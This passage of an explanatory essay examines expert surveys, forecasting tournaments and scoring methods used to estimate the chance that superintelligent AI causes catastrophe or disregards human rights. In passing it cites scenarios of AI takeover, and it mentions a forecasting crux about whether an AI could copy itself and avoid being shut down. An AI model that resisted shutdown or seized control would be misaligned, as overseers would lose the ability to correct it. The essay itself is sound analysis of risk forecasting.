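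The blogger Scott Alexander replied a few days later in *MR Tries the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to argue that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. If astronomers saw an alien starship approaching the Earth, nobody would know what the aliens wanted, but that would be no reason to feel safe. Alexander also considered whether a base rate could support the argument. None of the hundred or so major inventions since farming has killed everyone, which suggests a risk near 0%. But he also counted about a dozen times when a more intelligent species succeeded an earlier human ancestor, and all of those ancestors are gone, which suggests a risk near 100%. His count is loose, since some of those ancestors evolved into their successors and were not killed by them, but he used it only to show that people can get very different base rates by choosing different cases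 to count.

Cowen's premise also fails to support his conclusion. Even if every specific scenario is unlikely, the chance that an ASI disregards human rights depends on how many scenarios end that way. If there are a hundred scenarios with a probability of 1% each, and three of them end that way, the chance is 3%; if eighty do, it is 80%. The futures in which people keep all their rights are specific scenarios too. On a more charitable reading, Cowen was arguing that detailed forecasts deserve little weight, and was otherwise relying on the benefits of past technology. That would be a reference class argument, with the same weaknesses as the others.

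The opposite error is to treat ignorance as a reason to expect disaster. Alexander came close to it himself when he suggested that someone totally uncertain about a statement should give it 50%. Someone totally uncertain about ASI would then give 50% each to extinction, to disempowerment with survivors, and to full respect for human rights. These probabilities add up to 150%, but their total can't exceed 100% because at most one of the three outcomes can happen.

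Physicists at Los Alamos faced a milder version of the same situation when they asked whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. They concluded that it was very unlikely. Their 1946 report, which came after the first test in July 1945, still called for more work because the argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis. We now know that the atmosphere could not have caught fire. A 50% estimate based on the gaps in the argument would have been far too high, but it was still reasonable to ask for a better argument before the test.

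That request was about who has to prove what before anyone goes ahead, not about how likely the danger is. A drug regulator keeps an untested drug off the market without believing it probably kills people. Similarly, a government could demand evidence of safety before anyone builds an ASI, even if it estimated the risk to human rights at 5%.

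## What surveys and forecasting tournaments find

About half of the AI researchers in the latest large survey gave at least a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction or something comparably bad. Hubinger's "more than 10%" is for a narrower event, AI killing everyone within ten years, so the survey doesn't show that his view is ordinary in his field. The researchers' estimates had no deadline and could include a permanent loss of power that left people alive.

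### The 2026 expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how people can forecast better, runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Every month the institute surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters, and it also polls the public. In the ninth round, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, it asked how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years.

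Panellists answered for two possible futures. With slow progress, AI remains a capable assistant to human workers. With rapid progress, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. The table gives the median expert's answers, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

| AI progress | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
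| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute describes this as a fivefold difference in risk, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the difference for 2030 is more than twelvefold (1% ÷ 0.08%). The rapid scenario is the closest this panel came to assuming an ASI, although an AI that only matched the best humans would not be one. The 10% is therefore a better guide than the 2% to what the median expert would say about a superintelligence, though that expert might give a higher figure.

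Superforecasters were less worried about mass death than the experts were. Their median estimate for the same catastrophe by 2050, without assuming either scenario, was 0.88%, lower than the median expert's estimate under slow progress. But they thought a smaller disaster was slightly more likely than the experts did. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, compared with 62% for the median expert and 35% for the public. The superforecasters who went through Carlsmith's premises had been similarly confident that people would contain dangerous systems. Some LEAP panellists wrote that smaller disasters would push governments to adopt protective rules before one could kill a tenth of humanity.

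Doubts about when AGI will arrive also keep the earlier figures low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in the eighth round the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a median date of 2050 if they do. This implies roughly a 40% chance by 2050, half of the 80%. Assuming only AGI could cause a catastrophe, an expert with those views who gave a 2% chance of one by 2050 would be giving a chance of around 5% if AGI arrives by then.

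Medians also hide how much the panel disagrees. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and about half from each expert's own uncertainty. One question was whether AI will solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, by 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that a quarter of the experts gave this an 81% chance and another quarter only 30%. They disagreed this much on a question with a far clearer answer than whether an ASI would respect human rights.

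### The surveys of AI researchers

In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, AI Impacts surveyed people who publish AI research. In October 2023, 2,778 researchers answered its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). In one question, AI Impacts asked how likely they thought it was that future progress in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question gave no deadline and did not mention superintelligence. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%.

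AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies (10%) and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the same question was now 10% and the mean 18.3%. Across that wording and two others, 51% of the 1,489 answers were at least 10%, and 26% were at least 25%.

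The median doubled, but the mean rose by only about two percentage points, which suggests a smaller change of opinion. People tend to answer in round numbers such as 1%, 5% and 10%. When the share who say 10% or more passes one half, the median jumps from 5% to 10%, even if few people have changed their minds. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) found that this share was already close to half in 2023, at between 38% and 51% depending on the question.

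The 2024 answers were more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them, so they do not reflect researchers' reactions to the break-ins of 2026.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in 2022, gave participants much longer to think. Superforecasters and experts on several kinds of risk first forecast alone, then argued in teams and read other teams' reasoning, and could revise their forecasts at each stage. The institute could not reward correct predictions of human extinction, because no forecasters would be alive to receive the reward. For the long-run questions, it rewarded people for predicting what other forecasters would say, a method called reciprocal scoring. This gives people a reason to think carefully, but it rewards agreement whether or not the other forecasters are right.

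The table gives the median forecasts of 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts. The institute defined a catastrophe as more than 10% of humanity dying within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people surviving.

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
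| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Dividing each group's extinction figure for 2100 by its catastrophe figure gives a rough chance that a catastrophe would end in extinction, which is 18% for the superforecasters and 25% for the experts. The two groups nearly agreed on that chance and differed mainly on how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe.

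Months of argument did little to close the gap between the AI experts' estimates and the lower ones from superforecasters, who have excellent forecasting records, even though each group knew that the other thought its numbers were wrong. Neither group has proved clearly more accurate on the short-term questions that have since been resolved.

Surprisingly, the median LEAP expert gave a lower probability of catastrophe than the tournament's AI experts, even though AI improved enormously between 2022 and 2026. The tournament's experts gave 12% for a catastrophe by 2100 without assuming rapid progress, and the median LEAP expert gave 10% while assuming it. The most likely explanation is that the tournament recruited partly among people who already worked on existential risk, while LEAP includes economists and industry leaders. The superforecasters' estimate for 2050 rose only from 0.73% to 0.88%.

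### Why the two sides still disagreed

In 2023 the institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not, in what it called an adversarial collaboration. The worried participants were all experts in the subject, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. According to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%, about 170 times lower.

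The participants spent weeks reading and discussing each other's arguments, and neither group moved substantially towards the other, so poor understanding of the other side's arguments explains little of their disagreement.

Another possible explanation for the disagreement was that the groups expected different things in the next few years. To test this, the participants looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change people's minds about the long-run risk. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between the groups by about one percentage point out of twenty.

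Both groups also gave a chance of around 90% that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important work by 2100. They disagreed about what would follow and how soon. Their estimates differed by a factor of 170 on one question, but were close when the question covered the next thousand years and a wider set of harms, including extinction, a large fall in population and very low well-being. On that question, the sceptics gave 30% and the worried group 40%.

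The remaining disagreement was mostly a difference in outlook. The sceptics thought that the world usually changes slowly, and that anyone predicting the end of humanity needs very strong evidence. The worried participants thought that building something more capable than people is dangerous unless someone can show otherwise. The dispute was partly about the burden of proof, which would explain why more facts about AI did little to settle it.

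In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field looked at a different possibility, that experts disagree because some of them don't know the arguments. He surveyed 111 AI experts and found that they fell into two groups, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Most (78%) agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the usual name for MIRI's argument that almost any goal would give an AI reason to seek resources and control.

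The experts least familiar with AI safety concepts were also the least worried. Field takes this as a reason to explain the concepts better. That may help, but people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, so the correlation doesn't show that reading would worry the others. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration spent weeks on the arguments and still put the risk at about one in a thousand.

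### Who answers

The choice of respondents can change the result more than a year of events does. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard talk on AI risk, using a question adapted from the AI Impacts one. Before the event, the audience's mean was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' 16.2% in 2023. The organisers had added a note about AI progress being "unimpeded" and offered ranges to tick instead of a blank to fill in, but the gap is probably mainly due to people who go to a talk on AI risk being more worried than most. At a summit for leading figures in existential risk and AI safety in February 2026, 59 attendees gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100.

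Critics of AI Impacts suspect that its surveys also overrepresent worried researchers, who may be more willing to answer. Grace, Korzekwa and their colleagues checked the 2023 sample and found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates, but they could not check whether the people who never replied held different opinions.

In the 2024 survey, about 10% of the invited researchers replied, and their mean estimate across the three wordings was 18.2%. If the other 90% would have given a mean of 5%, the mean for everyone invited would be 0.1 × 18.2% + 0.9 × 5%, or about 6%. Nobody has shown that the nonrespondents' estimates would be that much lower, and the real difference may be small, but the survey alone can't rule out a difference that large.

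Katja Grace, who led all four surveys, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underrate the surveys' reliability because they misunderstand them. In 2023, only 1,321 of 2,778 respondents answered one wording of the extinction question because AI Impacts randomly assigned it to about half of them and gave the others a different version. It is easy to misread those figures as showing that more than half skipped the question.

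Selection bias can also lower the estimates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that surveys of AI researchers may include too many optimists, since optimism about the field is a reason to join it. Portfolio adds that the 2024 survey probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues AI Impacts drew on. Those people know the most about the newest systems but also have the strongest financial reasons to keep building them, so it is hard to guess whether their absence raises or lowers the estimates.

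### How the question changes the answer

In 2023 AI Impacts asked researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or disempowerment, and the median answer was 5%. A version given to some researchers asked about the chance that such an outcome would result from people's inability to control advanced AI, and its median was 10%. That probability should be no higher than the first, because the original question also covered AI wars and AI-designed viruses. Naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. A third version asked about the next hundred years, and its median was 5%, the same as with no deadline.

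The effect is even larger for questions about when AI will arrive. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave an even chance that machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked when every occupation could be fully automated, the answer was 2098. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates ought to be close together. A forecaster who needs a date for ASI could use either one, and the choice would greatly change the estimated probability of a disaster by 2050.

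Asking for percentages may inflate estimates of small risks. Someone who thinks extinction is extremely unlikely, but not impossible, will often write 1% because it is the smallest number that comes to mind. To test this, the Forecasting Research Institute asked some members of the public for a percentage and others for odds of the form "1 in X" with examples of other rare events. The median estimate for extinction caused by AI was a few percent in the first group and well under one in a million in the second. Either the odds format or the examples could have caused the difference.

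Both formats influence the answers, since a blank followed by a percent sign encourages numbers between 1 and 99, and examples of very rare events encourage very small ones. This effect is a good reason to distrust any public poll that reports a 2% or 5% chance of extinction. It is a weaker reason to distrust surveys of researchers, who are more used to small probabilities. It also can't explain why a quarter of them gave 25% or more, because someone who thought the chance was one in a million wouldn't round it up that far.

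Experts may be open to suggestion too. The background reading for the 2022 tournament listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk, and four of them were 5%. The AI experts' medians for 2050 and 2100 were close to 5% on several questions, though this may be a coincidence.

Even the answer to a carefully worded question can be misreported. LEAP asked panellists what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had been rapid, and the average expert predicted 23%. The institute first reported this as a 23% probability of rapid progress, but corrected the wording after readers objected, as comments on *Introducing LEAP* record. The two measures differ because an expert who is certain that progress will be slow could still expect 23% of a divided panel to call it rapid.

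### Questions about deaths, control and rights

Most of these studies measure deaths. If an ASI took control of every government and killed nobody, that would not count as a catastrophe under the LEAP question about mass deaths. By Christiano's estimates, most people would survive half of all takeovers, so someone who shared his view would have to give LEAP a probability of mass deaths far below their probability of losing control.

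The adversarial collaboration used an even stricter definition. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or at least a million years with the world economy below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million. An ASI that ruled over billions of people in a booming economy would not count. The institute also asked how likely it was that more than 60% of humanity would die within a five-year period before 2100. The worried group gave 32% and the sceptics 1%, a 32-fold difference, compared with about 170-fold for existential catastrophe.

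The AI Impacts question combines disempowerment with extinction, so a researcher who answers 10% might mean 9% for extinction and 1% for disempowerment with survivors, or the reverse. The answer is still useful as a lower limit for AI-caused disregard of human rights, which includes both outcomes. It is not quite a lower limit for disregard by an ASI, because weaker AI or people using it could cause some of those outcomes.

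None of these surveys includes a question about the probability that a superintelligence, if built, would disregard human rights. The nearest is a study by researchers at MIT and elsewhere, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after reading each other's reasons. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk. The researchers counted an outcome as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes the intangible harms as damage to democracy or privacy, which are matters of human rights.

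*New paper*, an announcement of the study, reports that the experts thought 18 of the 24 risks each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nothing changed. But the threshold for a catastrophe, $100 billion, is less than Hurricane Katrina cost. A bad year of cybercrime might pass it without large-scale rights violations, so the 10% can't serve as an estimate of how likely a superintelligence would be to disregard human rights. The study's most relevant result is about power centralisation, meaning that AI concentrates power in few hands. It was one of five risks that stayed above 10% even when the experts assumed affordable countermeasures, and 23.5% of the experts chose it as one of their three greatest concerns.

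In LEAP's ninth round, the median expert also gave roughly a 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, at least two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040. The same panel gave a 5% chance that AI will kill a tenth of humanity by 2050. Panellists who expected more authoritarian states cited AI's usefulness for surveillance, censorship and repression. In such a future, human rulers would be violating rights, perhaps with the help of an AI that obeys them.

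AI researchers seem to rank the dangers in a similar order. Portfolio reports that in the 2024 survey, about 70% thought authoritarian governments using AI to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, while 46% thought the same about powerful AI with badly set goals. These percentages are shares of people who are concerned and can't be converted into probabilities. A person may worry more about a likely harm than about a much worse but less likely one.

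In October 2026, the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers. The poll is one of the few to define artificial superintelligence (ASI), but it offered answers in words rather than probabilities. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30.4% of respondents found it very plausible, and another 33.3% somewhat plausible, that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years.

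### Turning many answers into one

Newspapers usually want a single expert figure, which can be calculated in several ways. If three experts put the probability of an event at 1%, 10% and 90%, the median is the middle answer, 10%, and the mean is (1% + 10% + 90%) ÷ 3, or about 34%.

A third method is the geometric mean of the odds. The three answers correspond to odds of 1/99, 1/9 and 9. Multiplying them and taking the cube root gives

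(1/99 × 1/9 × 9)^(1/3) ≈ 0.216

and converting these odds back into a probability gives 0.216 ÷ 1.216, or about 18%. The "expert view" is therefore 10%, 18% or 34%, although no expert has changed their mind.

Extreme answers also affect the three methods differently. In the table's second row, the most optimistic expert gives one in 100,000 instead of one in 100. In the third row, the most pessimistic expert gives 99.9% instead of 90%.

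| Answers | Median | Geometric mean of odds | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 10%, 90% | 10% | 18% | 34% |
| 0.001%, 10%, 90% | 10% | 2% | 33% |
| 1%, 10%, 99.9% | 10% | 51% | 37% |

Neither change affects the median. If an optimist answers 0.001% instead of 1%, the mean barely changes, but the geometric mean of odds falls from 18% to 2%. A single answer of 0% would reduce the geometric mean to zero. In the 2023 survey some researchers answered 0% and others 100%, so it could not be calculated without adjusting those answers. With this average, it also matters a great deal whether a survey asks for percentages or odds, because asking for odds produces answers like 0.001%.

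The geometric mean of odds gives the same result whether new evidence is applied before or after averaging. The ordinary mean does not. If the three experts learn something with a likelihood ratio of 2, their answers become about 2%, 18% and 95%, with a mean of 38%. Applying the same evidence to the original mean of 34% would give 50%. In 2014 the statistician Ville Satopää and colleagues also found that a version of the geometric method was more accurate than the ordinary mean on questions about world politics. They could check the results against known answers, which nobody can do for ASI.

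The best way to combine estimates depends on why the experts disagree. If each expert has seen different evidence, combining odds makes sense. If one of them is right and nobody can tell which, the mean is better for making decisions, for the same reason as in Bates's simulation. The median is least affected by careless or extreme answers, which are common in surveys, but it would stay at 10% even if the worried third of the experts became certain of disaster. Readers who see only one figure need to know how it was calculated, because in the 2023 survey the median was one in twenty and the mean was about one in six.

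Kauk asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question, and their median answer was 10.0%. The middle 90% of the models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the researchers AI Impacts surveyed. The models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations, and Kauk thinks they are largely repeating an average of what people have written. Their agreement adds little evidence about the risk, and it gives users the impression of a consensus that the researchers never reached.

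## Whether the figures can be tested

If a weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain and it rains, that doesn't prove her wrong. But after a few years of daily forecasts, anyone can check whether it rained on about 30% of the days she gave that figure. If it did, her forecasts are well calibrated.

Good calibration isn't enough to make a forecaster useful. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, someone who says 30% every day has perfect calibration, and nobody knows when to take an umbrella. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, also takes account of how well a forecaster tells wet days from dry ones. For one forecast it is

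(stated probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster's overall score is the average. Over ten days, three of them wet, the person who always says 30% scores 0.21. Someone who says 80% on the wet days and 10% on the dry ones scores 0.019.

A forecaster can expect the best score, which is the lowest, by reporting the probability she believes. If she thinks the chance is 30%, she can expect 0.21 for saying so, 0.25 for saying 50% and 0.30 for saying 0%. Forecasting sites use scores of this kind to compare their users. GJ Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* says the site's leaderboards rank people by how much more accurate they were than the crowd.

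### What a single event can show

Suppose one person gives each of ten similar events a 10% chance, another gives each a 90% chance, and exactly one happens. The first person's Brier score is 0.09 and the second's is 0.73. If the events are independent, this outcome is about 43 million times (9 to the power of 8) more probable under the first person's figures than under the second's.

A single event gives much weaker evidence about forecasts than many events do. Suppose one person puts the chance of an event at 10% and another at 90%. If it doesn't happen, that result is nine times more probable on the first person's figure, but the second can truthfully say that they expected to be wrong one time in ten. If the two figures are 1% and 10%, a non-event favours the lower one by a factor of only 1.1 (0.99 ÷ 0.90).

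Forecasts of human extinction are even harder to test, because people can only ever record that they survived, which always favours the lower estimate. If a superintelligence disregarded human rights, people might survive to score the forecasts, but they would learn the result too late to prevent the harm and might not be free to publish it. If nobody builds a superintelligence, forecasts of what one would do can't be scored.

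Some recent figures have deadlines close enough to check. *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Christiano told an audience there was a "maybe 20 percent" chance that within a year misaligned AI would prevent them from living normally, because they would be dead, enslaved or caught up in the damage. This comes closer than most published figures to a probability that AI will disregard human rights. But a year without such harm would be weak evidence against his figure, since someone who had said 1% would have given that outcome only about 1.2 times the probability Christiano did.

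The same month, the AI safety researcher Nikola Jurkovic warned of a 50% risk to humanity by 2030, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Poses 50% Risk to Humanity by 2030, Researcher Warns* (2026). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the median LEAP expert gives a 0.3% chance of an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2030. If both figures were for the same event and it didn't happen, the result would favour the expert by about two to one. Someone who had thought the two equally likely to be right would still give Jurkovic a one in three chance of being right.

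### The case against using the estimates

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that governments should not rely on such figures. Their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) begins with an invented forecast, an 80% chance that aliens will land within ten years. Nobody would act on that forecast without asking for evidence, and they think people should also ask for evidence of a 10% chance of extinction from AI. A government that limits people's freedom has to be able to explain why, so the forecaster must be able to explain the number.

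Narayanan and Kapoor see only three ways to justify a probability estimate. One is to use past frequencies. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk of an accident this way because there are many similar drivers, though the choice of data might change the estimate by about 20%. They argue that no past event is similar enough to extinction from AI, which makes it an extreme case of the reference class problem.

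An estimate can also come from a theory. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact large enough to threaten civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. They can use physics and data from nuclear tests to work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. There is no comparable theory of AI. Some people predict when AGI will arrive by estimating how many computations a human brain performs, but even a correct date would not show whether people would lose control of AGI.

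The estimates therefore rest on judgement. Among the AI experts in the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' reasons and found speculation much like everyone else's. Participants suggested, for example, that an AI might cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold, or that it might look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone.

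Narayanan and Kapoor think that even an excellent forecasting record does not justify trusting an unexplained estimate of the risk of extinction from AI, just as predicting elections well does not show skill at predicting alien landings. They add that ordinary scoring hardly penalises people for exaggerating small risks. In their example, two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. The two forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0% and 100%. It would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster got the better Brier score, and about a hundred million with the logarithmic score, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily.

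These enormous numbers depend on the set-up. If both forecasters answered the same questions, about 80,000 questions would be enough with the Brier score. A direct check would need far fewer. If someone gives 1% to each of 300 independent events, and the figures are right, there is only a 5% chance that none of them happens. Researchers could therefore find out whether a person exaggerates the chances of rare events in general. It would be much harder to show that accuracy about earthquakes and coups carries over to superintelligence, so the first objection is stronger than the second.

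Forecasters with good records disagree about AI. A participant in the online discussion *This 25% forecast is an order of magnitude different* asked why one group's estimate was ten times the 2% to 2.5% on the forecasting site Metaculus. The reply was that one of the forecasters involved had been about as accurate on his own as the whole Metaculus crowd.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the estimates are too high because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about AI may be more likely to take up forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that forecasters might also have reasons to guess too low, but leave those reasons out because they place the burden of proof on people who want restrictions. This rule doesn't help determine whether the estimates are too high or too low, though it may be fair in a political debate.

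Narayanan and Kapoor republished their essay in 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, and wrote that the newer estimates were no more rigorous. They do not object to numbers in general. Narayanan advises the LEAP panel, and both favour forecasts of AI milestones, on which forecasters can build a track record.

### Replies from forecasters

A product manager at Metaculus replied to the original essay with an example of how numbers can help explain a disagreement. One person puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million, and gives a 1% chance to a cyberattack, carried out with AI's help, that shuts down the American power grid for a day. Another puts extinction at 10% and the attack at 80%. When the attack happens, the first person is shocked and raises their estimate of extinction to one in a thousand, while the second learns little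 and moves to 10.2%.

The example contains a mistake. Someone who gives the attack a 1% chance, and would put extinction at one in a thousand after it, must already put extinction at one in 100,000 or more (0.01 × 0.001), at least ten times the example's figure of one in a million. Nobody could have caught the error if the estimate had been just "extremely unlikely", so the mistake supports the argument for using numbers.

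The reply also argued that people can be held accountable for the numbers they give. If AI repeatedly improves faster than someone predicted, others can give less weight to that person's assurances that it is harmless. This seems right, but those assurances should still get some weight, because a person could be wrong about the speed of progress and right about how a superintelligence would behave.

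Forecasts can also be useful when no obvious reference class exists. On 11 February 2022, the Metaculus crowd gave a 70% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine that year, while some commentators were still saying it would not. The invasion began on 24 February. But those forecasters could draw on troop movements and daily news, and the question was settled within weeks.

The most general reply is that people who refuse to give a number still have to act. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) says that whenever people make a decision, they implicitly forecast what is likely to happen. A government that lets companies build an ASI is treating the risk as low enough to accept. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that they too make a confident forecast when they say restrictions on AI development would probably increase the risk.

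People can misunderstand one another even when they use numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, who then chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%.

Another reader pointed out that a future test may be hard to interpret. If a superintelligence arrives and respects everyone's rights, we may not be able to tell whether the pessimists were wrong or whether people listened to them in time. An estimate of the danger from asteroids can leave out what people would do if they saw one coming, but there is no similar baseline without precautions for AI, because companies work on making their systems controllable as an ordinary part of building a product.

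Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody has shown skill at this kind of forecast, so a minister should not trust Hubinger's 10% as much as a hydrologist's estimate of a 10% chance of flooding. But the same objection applies to very low figures, and to the word "negligible". The forecasters' replies show that numbers help expose bad reasoning and compare views, but not that any of the numbers is accurate.

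### Whether the theory makes predictions

Barnett and colleagues make a related complaint about the theory behind the highest figures. They think a theory of how training shapes an AI's motives should make predictions about current systems, though they don't expect Yudkowsky and Soares to produce a hostile superintelligence as evidence. They argue that Yudkowsky and Soares predicted neither today's language models nor how easy it would be to make them behave in a friendly way, and later said their theory had been compatible with both all along. Barnett and colleagues call this closer to theology than to science.

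A prediction can arguably test a theory only against a rival that predicts something different. Many people once thought that AI would remain a collection of narrow tools, while those who warned about superintelligence expected general systems that pursue goals on their own. AI agents have made the second view look better. But some people expected such agents and still think they will be safe, so the arrival of agents is no evidence against their view.

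If the pessimists expect the same behaviour as Barnett and colleagues from every system weaker than an ASI, that behaviour isn't evidence for either side over the other. Both sides' theories about how an ASI would behave would still be untested.

The available evidence barely distinguishes the pessimists' theory from its rival, so it can't refute the theory or justify a figure like 95%. Someone who is almost certain of either theory must be relying on argument alone, and philosophers and engineers have often found flaws in arguments that once seemed conclusive. A figure below 1% has the same weakness if it is based on the friendliness of today's chatbots.

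### First results from the 2022 tournament

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate, and that both did far better than educated members of the public. However, individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue.

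Both groups underestimated AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome of four questions. The first three are about AI models' scores on standard tests.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
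| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If the four results were independent, they would be about 65 times more probable on the experts' figures than on the superforecasters'. But all four reflect the same surprise, the speed of AI progress, so they are much weaker evidence than that. On green technology both groups made the opposite error and expected too much progress. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median expert $3.50, but it cost $7.50.

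These results are relevant to estimates of the chance that somebody builds an ASI soon. A person who expected AI to succeed at the olympiad later than it did may also expect superintelligence too late, so their overall probability of disaster may be too low. But none of the four questions was about what an AI would do with power over people, so the answers can't be used to test estimates of how an ASI would behave once built.

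The institute also checked whether more accurate forecasters were more or less worried about the long run, and found correlations close to zero. This may be because skill at short-term questions has nothing to do with skill at judging extinction, or because 38 questions are too few to identify the best forecasters. The next large group of answers is due in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

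Scott Alexander writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Astral Codex Ten) that top forecasters have underestimated AI every year. His latest example is from the summer of 2026, when they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year. He suggests that starting from a base rate, which works well in most fields, may work worse in AI than reasoning from a big idea, such as the steady gains from training larger models. Some experts told him instead that the yearly misses look like separate errors but are all part of one long surprise. In either case, a superforecaster's record on politics is weaker evidence for their figures on ASI than it first appears.

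Another reason for caution is how far ahead the estimates look. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead. Many estimates of AI risk cover a much longer period, running to 2100.

### Predicting the other forecasters

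Reciprocal scoring, which the tournament used for its long-run questions, allows forecasts to be scored without waiting for the outcome. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) divide forecasters into two independent groups and reward each person for coming close to the other group's median. They illustrate the incentive with three forecasters who must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and who win a prize only if they all give the same answer. The three could win by all saying zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling.

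Any of these answers wins if everybody gives it. But if Bob and Charlie know that at least one person in the group always does the careful work, and they expect careful work to lead everyone to the same answer, their best strategy is to do the careful work too.

Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on questions whose answers they could check. They randomly assigned forecasters to reciprocal scoring, ordinary scoring or a control group with neither. The first two groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the control group. In a second study, superforecasters used reciprocal scoring to estimate how 13 American policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. They agreed on a ranking that the researchers think looks sound in hindsight.

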